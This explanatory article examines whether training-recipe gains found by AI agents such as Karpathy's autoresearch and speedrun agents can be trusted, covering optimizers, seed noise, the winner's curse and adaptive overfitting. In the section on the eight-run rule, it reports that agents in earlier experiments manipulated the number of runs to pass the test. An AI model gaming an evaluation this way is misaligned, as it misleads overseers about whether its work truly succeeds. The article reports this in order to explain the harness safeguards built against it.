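# Can researchers trust training improvements that AI finds and nobody can explain?

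## Training changes found by machines, and what it means to trust them

In an automated search for training improvements, software proposes changes to how a neural network trains, scores each change by running it, and keeps the ones that score best. The software may be an evolutionary algorithm or a reinforcement-learning system. Lately it is often an agent, a language model that edits code, launches runs, and uses the results to choose what to try next. These searches produce many improvements but only occasionally an explanation, so anyone who wants to use the improvements has to decide how far to trust a change that nobody can explain.

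In a well-known example from March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, left an agent alone for two days with the training code of a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune magazine, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Applying all 20 to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. According to a blog account, gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the search ran on a 12-layer version of Karpathy's nanochat model and the test on a 24-layer version. The time to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

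### Keep or revert

A human writes autoresearch's instructions in plain English, covering what to explore and what to leave alone. The agent may edit only one file, a training script of about 630 lines. Data Science Dojo's *karpathy autoresearch explained* breaks the cycle into five steps. The agent first reads the instructions and the whole script. It then chooses a change and edits the code. Next, it trains the model briefly. According to Garry's List's *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab*, every run in the version Karpathy published lasts exactly five minutes, whatever the edit. The agent then reads the validation score and peak memory use from the log. If the score has improved, the agent commits the edit to git, which stores successive versions of the code, and starts the next cycle from the edited script. If not, it restores the old script and tries something else.

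The agent normally has some hypothesis behind an edit, but the hypothesis doesn't affect whether the edit stays. The procedure keeps an edit that helps for a reason the agent never considered, and rejects a well-argued one that makes the score slightly worse. After twenty accepted edits, the training recipe (the full set of choices for a run, from optimizer to data) includes twenty changes, each tested only on top of the ones before it. The recipe comes without an explanation because no step of the procedure requires one.

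### What the agent is adjusting

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss on the current batch of text would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves all the weights a small way against their gradients, thousands of times.

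The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into those moves. The learning rate scales each move, and the schedule varies the learning rate over the run, usually lowering it toward zero at the end. A model can do well on its training text by memorizing it, so researchers compare recipes by validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Autoresearch uses a similar measure, validation bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

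Three optimizers supply most of the raw material for the searches. Write W for a matrix of weights, G for its gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum accumulates past gradients in a matrix M, where they fade by a factor β at each step:

M ← βM + G,  W ← W − ηM

Slopes that persist from batch to batch add up in M, and noise mostly cancels.

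Adam works on each weight w separately and tracks two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,  w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

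Muon treats the weight matrix as a whole. It accumulates momentum as SGD does and then orthogonalizes the result:

M ← μM + G,  W ← W − η · polar(M)

A matrix stretches space by certain factors along certain perpendicular directions. The singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ puts the factors, called singular values, in S and the directions in U and V. The polar operation discards the factors and returns UVᵀ, so the update has equal strength in every direction. According to *muon sgd* (2026), the reason for doing this is that raw momentum tends to concentrate in a few directions with large singular values.

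Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be slow. Muon approximates it by Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication; *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article on speeding the method up, gives the derivation. Scale M so that its singular values lie between 0 and 1, call the result X, and repeat:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Because the columns of U and V are perpendicular and of unit length, (XXᵀ)X equals US³Vᵀ. The multiplication keeps the directions and cubes the singular values, and the last term likewise raises them to the fifth power. Each pass therefore turns every singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. The *Muon* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, gives default coefficients of a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. With these, five passes take a singular value of 0.1 to about 0.71 and one of 0.01 to about 0.70, so values that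 began a factor of ten apart end up nearly equal, though neither reaches 1. PyTorch restricts Muon to the weight matrices of hidden layers and leaves the rest to a standard optimizer such as AdamW.

Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, but the extra multiplications make each step take longer. *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts the iteration at 2% to 17% of total training time, depending on the setup.

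### The nanoGPT optimizer speedrun

Much of the public evidence on agents comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest that the researcher Keller Jordan set up, in which people compete to train a small model as efficiently as possible. Earlier tracks were scored by training time, but the optimizer track is scored by the number of training steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a report by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes the track's rules. Every entrant uses the same data and the same architecture, a GPT with 124 million weights. Entrants may change the optimizer, the schedule, the initialization (the starting values of the weights) and related settings such as weight decay. Because training time doesn't count, there is no penalty for an optimizer that takes longer per step. Most submissions start from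 the Muon optimizer.

In May 2026 Prime Intellect set two agents to work on this track. They made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human mark of 2,990. In August the company followed up with *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a report on 153 agent runs using 18 AI models without internet access. The agents started from the recipe they had to beat, a tuned baseline that took 3,290 steps. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726. A human entry awaiting acceptance at the time took 2,600.

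Rerunning a recipe with different random starting values changes the final loss a little (this is called seed noise), so a contest judged on single runs would reward luck. A record in the August exercise therefore required a mean loss below 3.27859 across eight runs, instead of 3.28. Luck alone would produce that margin about once in a thousand tries.

The recipe for the May record, for example, uses a variant of Muon for some weight matrices and another optimizer, SOAP, for others. It sets a floor of 0.3825 on the size of an update relative to the weights it changes, and Prime Intellect gives no derivation for that number. It also adds two damping constants and a schedule written for 3,050 steps, although the run reaches its target 120 steps earlier.

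### From formulas to stacks

Machine search for optimizers is older than agents, and its early products were much easier to read. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network, the controller, to write update rules as short formulas. Its ingredients included the gradient, its running average and the sign of either. Each candidate rule trained a two-layer image classifier for five passes over the data, generally in under ten minutes. The classifier's accuracy on 5,000 images outside its training set then served as the controller's reward. The search spaces typically held between a million and a hundred billion rules. One product, AddSign, replaces the gradient g with

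(1 + sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

where m is the running average of g. It doubles the step for weights whose current gradient agrees in sign with the recent average, and freezes the weights where the two disagree. Rules from this toy setting carried over to bigger ones: Bello and colleagues reported gains of up to 0.4% in accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and up to 0.7 points on a standard translation score in Google's translation system. Lion, which Google researchers found in 2023 by evolving short programs, is again a rule of a few lines.

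In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents edit whole training programs in 1,197 trials across three small training tasks, with no human choosing among proposals. The agents kept 45 changes. Another 592 trials ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. The agents improved all three starting recipes by combining known techniques, and Prime Intellect likewise found no fundamentally new method in its August runs. Most of the ingredients in today's recipes are therefore familiar, but it is unclear why a particular combination, at particular settings, works better than similar ones.

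Kahn reports that some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that large labs have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older search over network designs was "totally useless by comparison", since an agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Karpathy has the stronger argument about capability, but both methods raise the same question of trust because both select on a measured score.

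### What a reported gain may claim

Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, posted that autoresearch ran 37 experiments overnight on internal company data and delivered a 19% gain. Someone who reports a number like that may be making three separate claims.

The most modest claim about a training change is that the gain is real. This means that if someone repeated both the old and new recipes many times, with new random seeds and on text not used in the search, the new recipe would still perform better on average. A broader claim specifies the model sizes, datasets, training lengths and hardware for which the gain holds. A third claim explains why the gain occurs by giving a mechanism, a causal process stated precisely enough to predict new results.

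Knowing why an improvement works helps researchers predict where else it will work. On one of the tasks that Ning and colleagues set, agents raised a small model's score on a benchmark of general language ability from 0.1618 to 0.2244 within a fixed time budget. Part of the gain came from speed. An agent moved the attention computation from a slow software path to a faster one, and later edits used the saved time to train on more text. That part of the gain should disappear on a machine where attention already takes the fast path.

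A change can also have a good mathematical rationale and still fail to improve training. During the August speedruns, the model Kimi K3 tried to make Muon's approximate orthogonalization more exact. The original coefficients left singular values anywhere between 0.68 and 1.13, while the new ones brought them within 0.1% of 1 in high-precision arithmetic. Yet the training run finished at a slightly higher loss, 3.28895 compared with 3.28684 for the old coefficients, according to Prime Intellect. Seed noise could produce a gap that small, so the experiment does not prove that exact orthogonalization does harm.

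Muon, a human design, is in the opposite position because it is widely used and partly explained. Large models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 train with it. *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* proves that a few passes of the Newton-Schulz iteration give the same rate of convergence as exact orthogonalization, up to a constant factor that approaches 1 very quickly as the number of passes grows. This explains why five passes, which take little compute, are enough. The paper also proves that Muon has an advantage over SGD with momentum, but in practice Muon has to beat AdamW.

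Different evidence bears on each claim:

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with new seeds | The gain is real | Whether the validation data still gives a fair score after many comparisons |
| A final check on holdout data, which the search never sees | The gain is real | Other datasets and model sizes |
| Comparison with a well-tuned baseline | The gain is real, and more than a sign of neglected tuning | Other settings, where the best tuning may differ |
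| Ablation (removing or switching off one part) | Which parts carry the gain, a first step toward why | The process by which they do so |
| Tests of transfer to other sizes, data or tasks | Where the gain holds | Settings that nobody tried |
| Live use | The gain is real and holds in one working system | Why it occurs |
| Studies of how an optimizer works | Why the gain occurs and, by prediction, where | Whether a given recipe beats its rivals |

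Karpathy's 11% gain is mainly evidence that the changes also work on a larger model, though it covers only one doubling of depth. It is also some evidence that the gain is real, since there would be no reason to expect edits that were merely lucky on the small model to help a larger one. The larger model trained for nearly two hours, which partly addresses the concern that five-minute runs favour changes that help early and hurt later. The twenty changes together saved about 13 minutes, but that total doesn't show which changes saved the time or why.

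## Repeated runs: telling a gain from luck

The random seed of a training run sets both the initial weights and the order of the training text. Anyone who compares two recipes using one run of each is therefore partly comparing two seeds.

To tell a gain from luck, researchers can rerun the old recipe unchanged and measure how much its results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had skipped this step and treated differences between single runs as differences between recipes. When the researchers varied only the random seed, the results spread roughly twice as widely as the usual error bar, which accounts for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

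### How large the noise is

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a model with 300 million weights five times, varying both the initial weights and the data order. The final loss had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.0082. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the results are consistent with earlier work in which a very small disturbance produced most of the variation.

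The size of the noise depends on the setup. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.006 for a model of 125 million weights, depending on the optimizer, with three seeds for each. The researchers did not repeat every configuration of their larger model, because one long run takes 120,000 steps. The small model's noise therefore has to serve as an estimate of the larger model's noise.

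Runs with the same seed still vary somewhat. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8 and then 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and for some operations the order in which the threads finish changes from run to run. Over thousands of training steps, these rounding differences grow enough to change the loss measurably. On the nanoGPT speedrun, according to Prime Intellect, this same-seed variation is much smaller than seed noise.

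### The eight-run rule

The speedrun's optimizer track allows for seed noise in its rules. Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization*, give the condition that n runs of a recipe have to meet:

(3.28 − mean loss) × √n ≥ 0.004

The square root is there because averaging n independent runs divides the noise by √n. For eight runs, √8 is 2.83, so the mean must be at least 0.00141 below 3.28, which gives the threshold of 3.27859 in Prime Intellect's August harness.

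The noise in a single run follows from the margin of 0.00141, which luck produces about once in a thousand tries. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the recipe's true average is exactly 3.28, just short of deserving a pass. A normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean once in a thousand tries, so 0.00141 is 3.09 standard deviations of an eight-run mean, and one standard deviation of that mean is 0.00046. A single run's standard deviation is √8 times as large, or 0.0013. Hu and colleagues quote the same figure from the contest's rules.

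Their experiments also allow a rough conversion of loss into steps. PhysMuon, a modified Muon, passed the bar at step 3,085. At step 3,250 its mean loss was 0.011 below that of the ordinary tuned baseline, which had still not passed. PhysMuon's loss therefore fell by less than 0.011 over those 165 steps, or less than 0.00007 per step. At that rate, the seed noise in one run corresponds to at least about 20 steps.

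The one-in-a-thousand figure holds for a single attempt with the number of runs chosen in advance. The contest's formula accepts any number of runs, so an entrant could keep adding them until the average fell below the threshold by chance. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect saw agents manipulate the number of runs to pass the test. The August harness therefore trains every claimed record exactly eight times, on seeds the agent cannot change, and a frozen script checks the result. But every claim uses the same eight seeds, so an agent that makes many claims could end up with a recipe that happens to suit them. Rerunning the winning recipe on eight new seeds would show whether this had happened, and would take little compute.

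### The best of 700 worthless changes

If an agent tries 700 changes, as Karpathy's did, and none has any effect, the results will still differ by chance. With one run per change, each with its own seed, the results are 700 draws from the same normal distribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0013, the lowest result will on average be 3.14 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.004. The change that produced it will therefore look 0.004 better than average, worth about 60 steps at the rate above, despite having no effect.

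A keep-if-lowest rule would also accept several worthless changes along the way. After one run of the baseline, the first change has a 1/2 chance of scoring lower, since the two recipes are equally good. The second has a 1/3 chance of being the lowest of three, and so on down to 1/701 for the last. These chances add up to 6.1, so the log would contain about six false improvements. This count holds whatever the shape or size of the noise, as long as all the runs are independent draws from one distribution.

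Real proposals include harmful, neutral and helpful changes. Harmful changes beat the best score less often than neutral ones, so they lower the number of false gains. Large real gains raise it, because after each one the best score comes from a single run, and the next worthless change again has a 1/2 chance of beating it. If four large gains were spread evenly through 700 otherwise worthless changes, there would also be more than 20 false gains. Karpathy's 20 changes sped up a bigger model when applied together, but several of them may still have contributed nothing.

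Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. A score is part quality and part luck, and choosing the best score selects for both. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt the standard result, which decision analysts know as the optimizer's curse and which also affects companies that test many small changes to a website. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects among K candidates, e the standard deviation of the noise, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates, 3.14 for 700). If the noise is independent between candidates, then on average:

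apparent lead of the best candidate over the average one = κ√(s² + e²)

real share of that lead = s² / (s² + e²)

If true effects vary as much as the noise, with both at 0.0013, the best of 700 looks 0.0058 better than average and is really 0.0029 better. If true effects vary only a quarter as much as the noise, the best still looks 0.0042 better but is really about 0.0002 better. The second case is probably closer to the truth late in a search, when most remaining changes do very little.

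Hu and Tang checked the formula on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions at a time and keeping the one that scored best. The noise came from scoring on a small set of questions instead of from training seeds, but the same formula applies. For rewrites accepted in the first round, scores on 16 questions overstated the gain by 9.1 percentage points on average, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 0.1 points, compared with a predicted 1.3. The predictions were several points off in individual settings, so the formula is better for estimating roughly how large the overstatement is than for correcting a particular score.

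To avoid accepting lucky gains, Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change: significance tests, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs, and a rule that chose a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole loops, none of these beat simply keeping any change that scored better. On one question-classification task, the significance test reduced the real improvement by 7 to 12 points.

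One possible reason is that a keep-if-better loop already has a hidden threshold, because the current best recipe probably had a lucky run and later candidates have to beat that score. In the example above, a loop that remeasured its current best before every comparison would accept half of the worthless changes, about 350 instead of six. The threshold also rejects real improvements. Once luck has lowered the score to beat by 0.004, a change that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 passes in only about one run in a hundred. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, though their experiments did not isolate it as the cause.

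For someone deciding whether to adopt the final recipe, the acceptance rule matters less than testing the recipe again after the search. Running the original and final recipes several times each, on seeds the search never used, gives an estimate of the gain that is not inflated by the selection of lucky runs. These reruns do not remove any bias from reusing the same validation text.

### Comparing recipes on the same seed

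If one run's loss has a standard deviation of σ = 0.0013 across seeds, the difference between two recipes run on different seeds has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0013, or 0.0018. A change that really lowers the loss by 0.001 would look harmful in nearly three comparisons out of ten. If both recipes use the same seed, they usually share their starting weights and data order, and part of the noise cancels. If the two results have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.0006. Without pairing, that precision would take ten times as many runs.

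*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives some idea of how much variation between runs a shared seed can remove. Changing the initialization seed moved the training-loss curve by an average of 0.011, and changing the data order moved it by 0.016. When both seeds were fixed, three runs that the paper's theory predicts will coincide stayed within 0.0026 of one another. Sharing a seed probably helps less when a change alters the initialization itself, as the speedrun permits, because the same seed then produces different starting weights.

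Even when both recipes are run with the same seed, the change may happen to suit that seed. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses seven pairs of runs and a sign-flip test. If a change has no effect, each paired difference is equally likely to favour either recipe, so all seven favour the new one with probability 1/128, or 0.0078. The test does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, no matter how large the differences are, and a p-value below 0.001 requires at least ten pairs.

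Three seeds are still common. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares six optimizers with AdamW on each task, paired by seed, and counts a difference as resolved if it exceeds twice its standard error across three seeds. A standard error estimated from three numbers is very uncertain. With normal errors, an optimizer no different from AdamW would pass that rule about 18% of the time, so on average about one of six such optimizers would pass by luck. The largest gap in the benchmark was 59 standard errors, far too large to be luck. The smallest resolved gap was 2.2 standard errors, which the paper describes as marginal.

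### What agents did about noise

Prime Intellect's August 2026 study shows how agents try to tell a gain from luck when nobody does the statistics for them. Each of the 153 runs had a machine with eight Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs. The agent received the training script and a rulebook, and was told that a better method existed. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising, in one case for more than eight days.

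The rulebook's estimate of seed noise was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of trusting that estimate, and those runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered the variation between runs with the same seed, which Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the rulebook. Several models then redesigned their screening to use shared seeds, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

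The stronger agents retested borderline changes on three seeds and did eight runs only when their own noise estimates suggested that a change would probably pass. They also returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning one of Adam's averaging constants under a new recipe, and Fable 5 gained 31 steps from one late retest. Weaker agents abandoned whole families of ideas after a single seed and discarded gains that were too small to pass on their own. The arithmetic gives good reason to think that measuring noise helped, but this comparison does not prove it, since a capable agent is likely to do many things well.

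| Model | Best record (steps) | Record after 24 hours | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 3,010 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, best harness | 2,930 | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 3,100 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Chance affects the search as well as the training. Two runs of the same model with the same harness (the software around the model) ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point, so their order could have been chance. The final gap of 194 steps is much larger, although Fable 5 also ran three times as long. Because Prime Intellect continued only the best of several runs, the results in the table are probably better than one more run of each agent would achieve. This selection doesn't cast doubt on the recipes themselves,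 because each passed its own eight-run check.

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in an automated research system built on GPT-5.2. Five searches from identical inputs reached between 0.964 and 1.020 bits per byte and averaged 0.994. The main comparison used one search that had reached 0.970. When the researchers removed the system's written memory of past experiments, a single search reached 0.994, which they counted as 2.5% worse. But the complete system also averaged 0.994, so this experiment gives no evidence that the memory helped.

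### Passing the target and beating the record

The eight-run rule tests whether a recipe reaches a loss of 3.28 in the claimed number of steps. It does not show that the recipe is better than the previous record-holder, because the older recipe might also have passed at the lower step count if anyone had tried it.

Suppose a new recipe passes the eight-run check at 2,925 steps, five fewer than the 2,930 that Prime Intellect's better agent needed in May. This is weak evidence that the new recipe beats the old one, but good evidence that it reaches the target, since a recipe that just missed the target would pass about once in a thousand tries.

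Each step is worth less than 0.00007 in loss, so a five-step lead is worth less than 0.00035. The difference between two eight-run means has a standard deviation of 0.00065, nearly twice that. If two recipes are equally good, a given one will still lead the other by at least one standard deviation about one time in six. Confirming a real five-step lead at the one-in-a-thousand significance level would take more than 260 unpaired runs of each recipe. The contest's overall progress from above 3,200 steps to about 2,600 is far too large to be luck, but the order of neighbouring records is often uncertain.

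In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, entrants fit a language model and its code into 16 megabytes. A new record on the ten-minute track must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss used here), and entrants must supply enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. These rules prevent a series of tiny, doubtful records, but they also exclude real gains smaller than 0.005 nats.

Some agent studies use a much weaker test. The optimizer task in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) stops a run at the first step where the validation loss reaches 3.28 and takes that step as the score. A low score may reflect a lucky seed or a momentary dip as the loss fluctuates between checks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats these two sources of noise separately, averaging the last several checkpoints of each run before calculating the spread between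 seeds.

### Who repeats the run

A team can rule out a lucky seed by rerunning its own recipe on new seeds, but it will also repeat any mistake in its code. Hu and colleagues ran a similar check after they replaced the momentum in a record speedrun recipe with a mixture of fast and slow averages. Their first set of runs reached the target at step 2,635, and an independent repeat on another GPU reached it at step 2,645.

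Another team can rerun the published code to rule out that a result depended on the first team's machine or was selected from many unreported results. The speedrun's own tuned baseline did slightly worse under this test. The leaderboard had accepted it at 3,250 steps, but on Prime Intellect's machines it passed only at 3,290. When Hu and colleagues reran it on eight seeds, it failed to pass within 3,250. The original number may have been a little lucky, or differences in hardware and software may have affected the result. A 40-step shift is large enough to complicate comparisons between machines. Hu and colleagues' 55-step gain over the previous record, for example, compares their own runs on one type of GPU with the record holder's logs from another. Running both recipes on the same machine would give stronger evidence of a gain.

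The hardest way to replicate a result is from a written description, without the code. Success rules out a bug or an unmentioned detail in the original program as the source of the gain. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* set agents 19 such tasks. Each agent received the script of one speedrun record and, in some versions, hints about the next record, ranging from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The agents struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints. Such a failure is hard to interpret because either the agent or the description may be at fault. It is even harder to interpret when the recipe is unexplained, because nobody knows which constants matter and the description has to include them all.

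## Reusing the same validation data

A search that makes hundreds of choices based on scores from one fixed sample of validation text may end with a recipe that suits that sample better than it suits other text from the same source. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Rerunning the winning recipe with eight new seeds would not reveal it, because the seeds change how the model trains, but all eight scores would still come from the same text.

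Suppose the validation text contains a larger share of sports reports than its source does. A change that slightly improves the model's predictions on sports reports and slightly worsens them on other text could then lower the validation loss. The agent would keep the change and build on it. The gain would appear with every random seed but disappear on a fresh sample of validation text.

A gain can also disappear on text from another source simply because that text is different, even if the search overfitted nothing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate these causes. Write S for the old test sample and D for its source, S′ and D′ for a new sample and its source, and L for a trained model's average loss on each. Then:

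L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the difference between the model's loss on the old sample and its loss on the source of that sample. L(D) − L(D′) is the difference in the model's loss between the old and new sources, and L(D′) − L(S′) is the difference due to chance in drawing the new sample. The formula doesn't include seed noise because it applies to models that have finished training.

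### How feedback speeds up overfitting

Picking the best of many scores fits a sample slowly, but using the scores to design the next attempt can fit it much faster. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Contestants predict 12,000 yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard scores 4,000 of them. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each label.

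Each kept submission is right on slightly more than half of the 4,000 scored labels, and the vote combines these advantages. By a normal approximation, 700 random submissions would produce a vote that is right on about 59% of the scored labels, while the best single submission among them would reach only about 52.5%. The vote is right half the time on the other 8,000 labels, because the attacker has learned nothing about them.

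An agent that reads each score before writing its next edit gets the same kind of information, though it would rarely use that information as efficiently.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n independent examples can stray from the true mean, provided that every value lies between 0 and 1. For a model chosen without looking at the sample:

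P(|validation loss − true loss| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With k models, the chance that at least one of them strays is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the margin that covers all k models at once:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

For 5,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 3.2 for 700 and 4.2 for a million. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k appears inside a logarithm.

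The formula applies only to models that someone could have listed before seeing the sample. An agent's fiftieth model depends on the first 49 scores, so nobody could have listed all 50 in advance. One remedy is to list every model the agent might have proposed after any possible scores. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so there are 5,001⁴⁹ possible sequences of 49 scores. With that many models, the margin is about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

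### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, shrinks the list by limiting what the contestant learns. The leaderboard's organizer fixes a step size η. If a new model's loss is lower than the best so far by more than η, the Ladder publishes the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best, and the contestant learns only that the new model didn't improve on it by more than η.

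The proof works by counting possible histories. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the Ladder can publish only about 1/η improvements. Every other reply repeats the previous loss, so a list of when each improvement came and what loss was published records everything the contestant has seen after t submissions. That list needs at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η) bits, so the number of possible histories is at most 2 raised to that power, and the union bound covers all of them.

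A larger step allows fewer possible histories but makes the published loss less precise. With the best choice of step, the error after k submissions is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it hardly grows with k. On a leaderboard that publishes every score to five decimal places, the voting attack can produce an error of order √(k/n). The Ladder can give a better guarantee because it only requires the best loss so far to be accurate.

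Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step. It compares the new model with the best model so far on each example, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. On 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's scoring.

They suggest this may explain why reuse often does little harm. An analyst who uses the test data only to check whether a model is clearly better than the last one is in effect running the Ladder. The Ladder's guarantee doesn't apply to the similar keep-or-revert rule in autoresearch, because autoresearch's agent also reads the exact score of every rejected edit and keeps improvements of any size.

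### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Researchers have found much less adaptive overfitting than the worst case allows. They had tuned models against two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues collected new test images by repeating the procedures that had produced the originals. Existing models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images.

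The models with the highest original scores tended to lose less on the new test sets. This suggests that years of tuning on the old test sets didn't cause the drop, because later models had been tuned more and should then have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, the best model's score fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the weakest model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

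Much of the ImageNet drop came from how Recht's team chose the new images. They matched new images to old ones by the share of human annotators who accepted the label, usually measured with about ten annotators per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the candidate images were harder on average than ImageNet's, so a high measured share was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet image. This is the winner's curse again, in the construction of the test instead of the choice of model. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for it, 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

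Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because they usually split one dataset at random into public and private test data. Kaggle shows each team its score on the public data during the contest and ranks the teams on the private data at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests, some with up to 35,000 submissions. They found little sign of overfitting, with effects typically below one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries.

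The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, in one case 90 examples, or public and private parts that were not split at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, based on the accuracy contests. Their most sensitive statistical test found larger gaps among top submissions than chance would predict, but it wrongly assumed that submissions were independent. Overfitting by a fraction of a point is therefore still possible. That hardly matters for most Kaggle contests, but many changes in a speedrun recipe improve results by less than that.

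### Counting short descriptions

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) proposes that reusing validation data does little harm because successful recipes have short descriptions. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the recipe they keep is often a brief list of familiar choices, which can carry only a little information about the validation sample.

They test the idea on AI agents, which have an advantage over human researchers because a fresh copy of an agent remembers nothing of an earlier search. An explorer agent uses validation scores to search for a good recipe. A compressor agent then condenses the recipe into a short prompt. Finally, a reproducer agent uses the prompt and the training data to train a model, without seeing the explorer's code or any validation data.

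If the prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are no more than V^(B+1) possible prompts. Each leads to one model once the randomness in the reproducer and its training is fixed. The union bound then gives:

ε = √( [(B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)] / 2n )

For 5,000 examples, 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a δ of 5%, the numerator is 33 × 11.51 + 3.69, or about 384. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.196, a margin of almost 20 percentage points.

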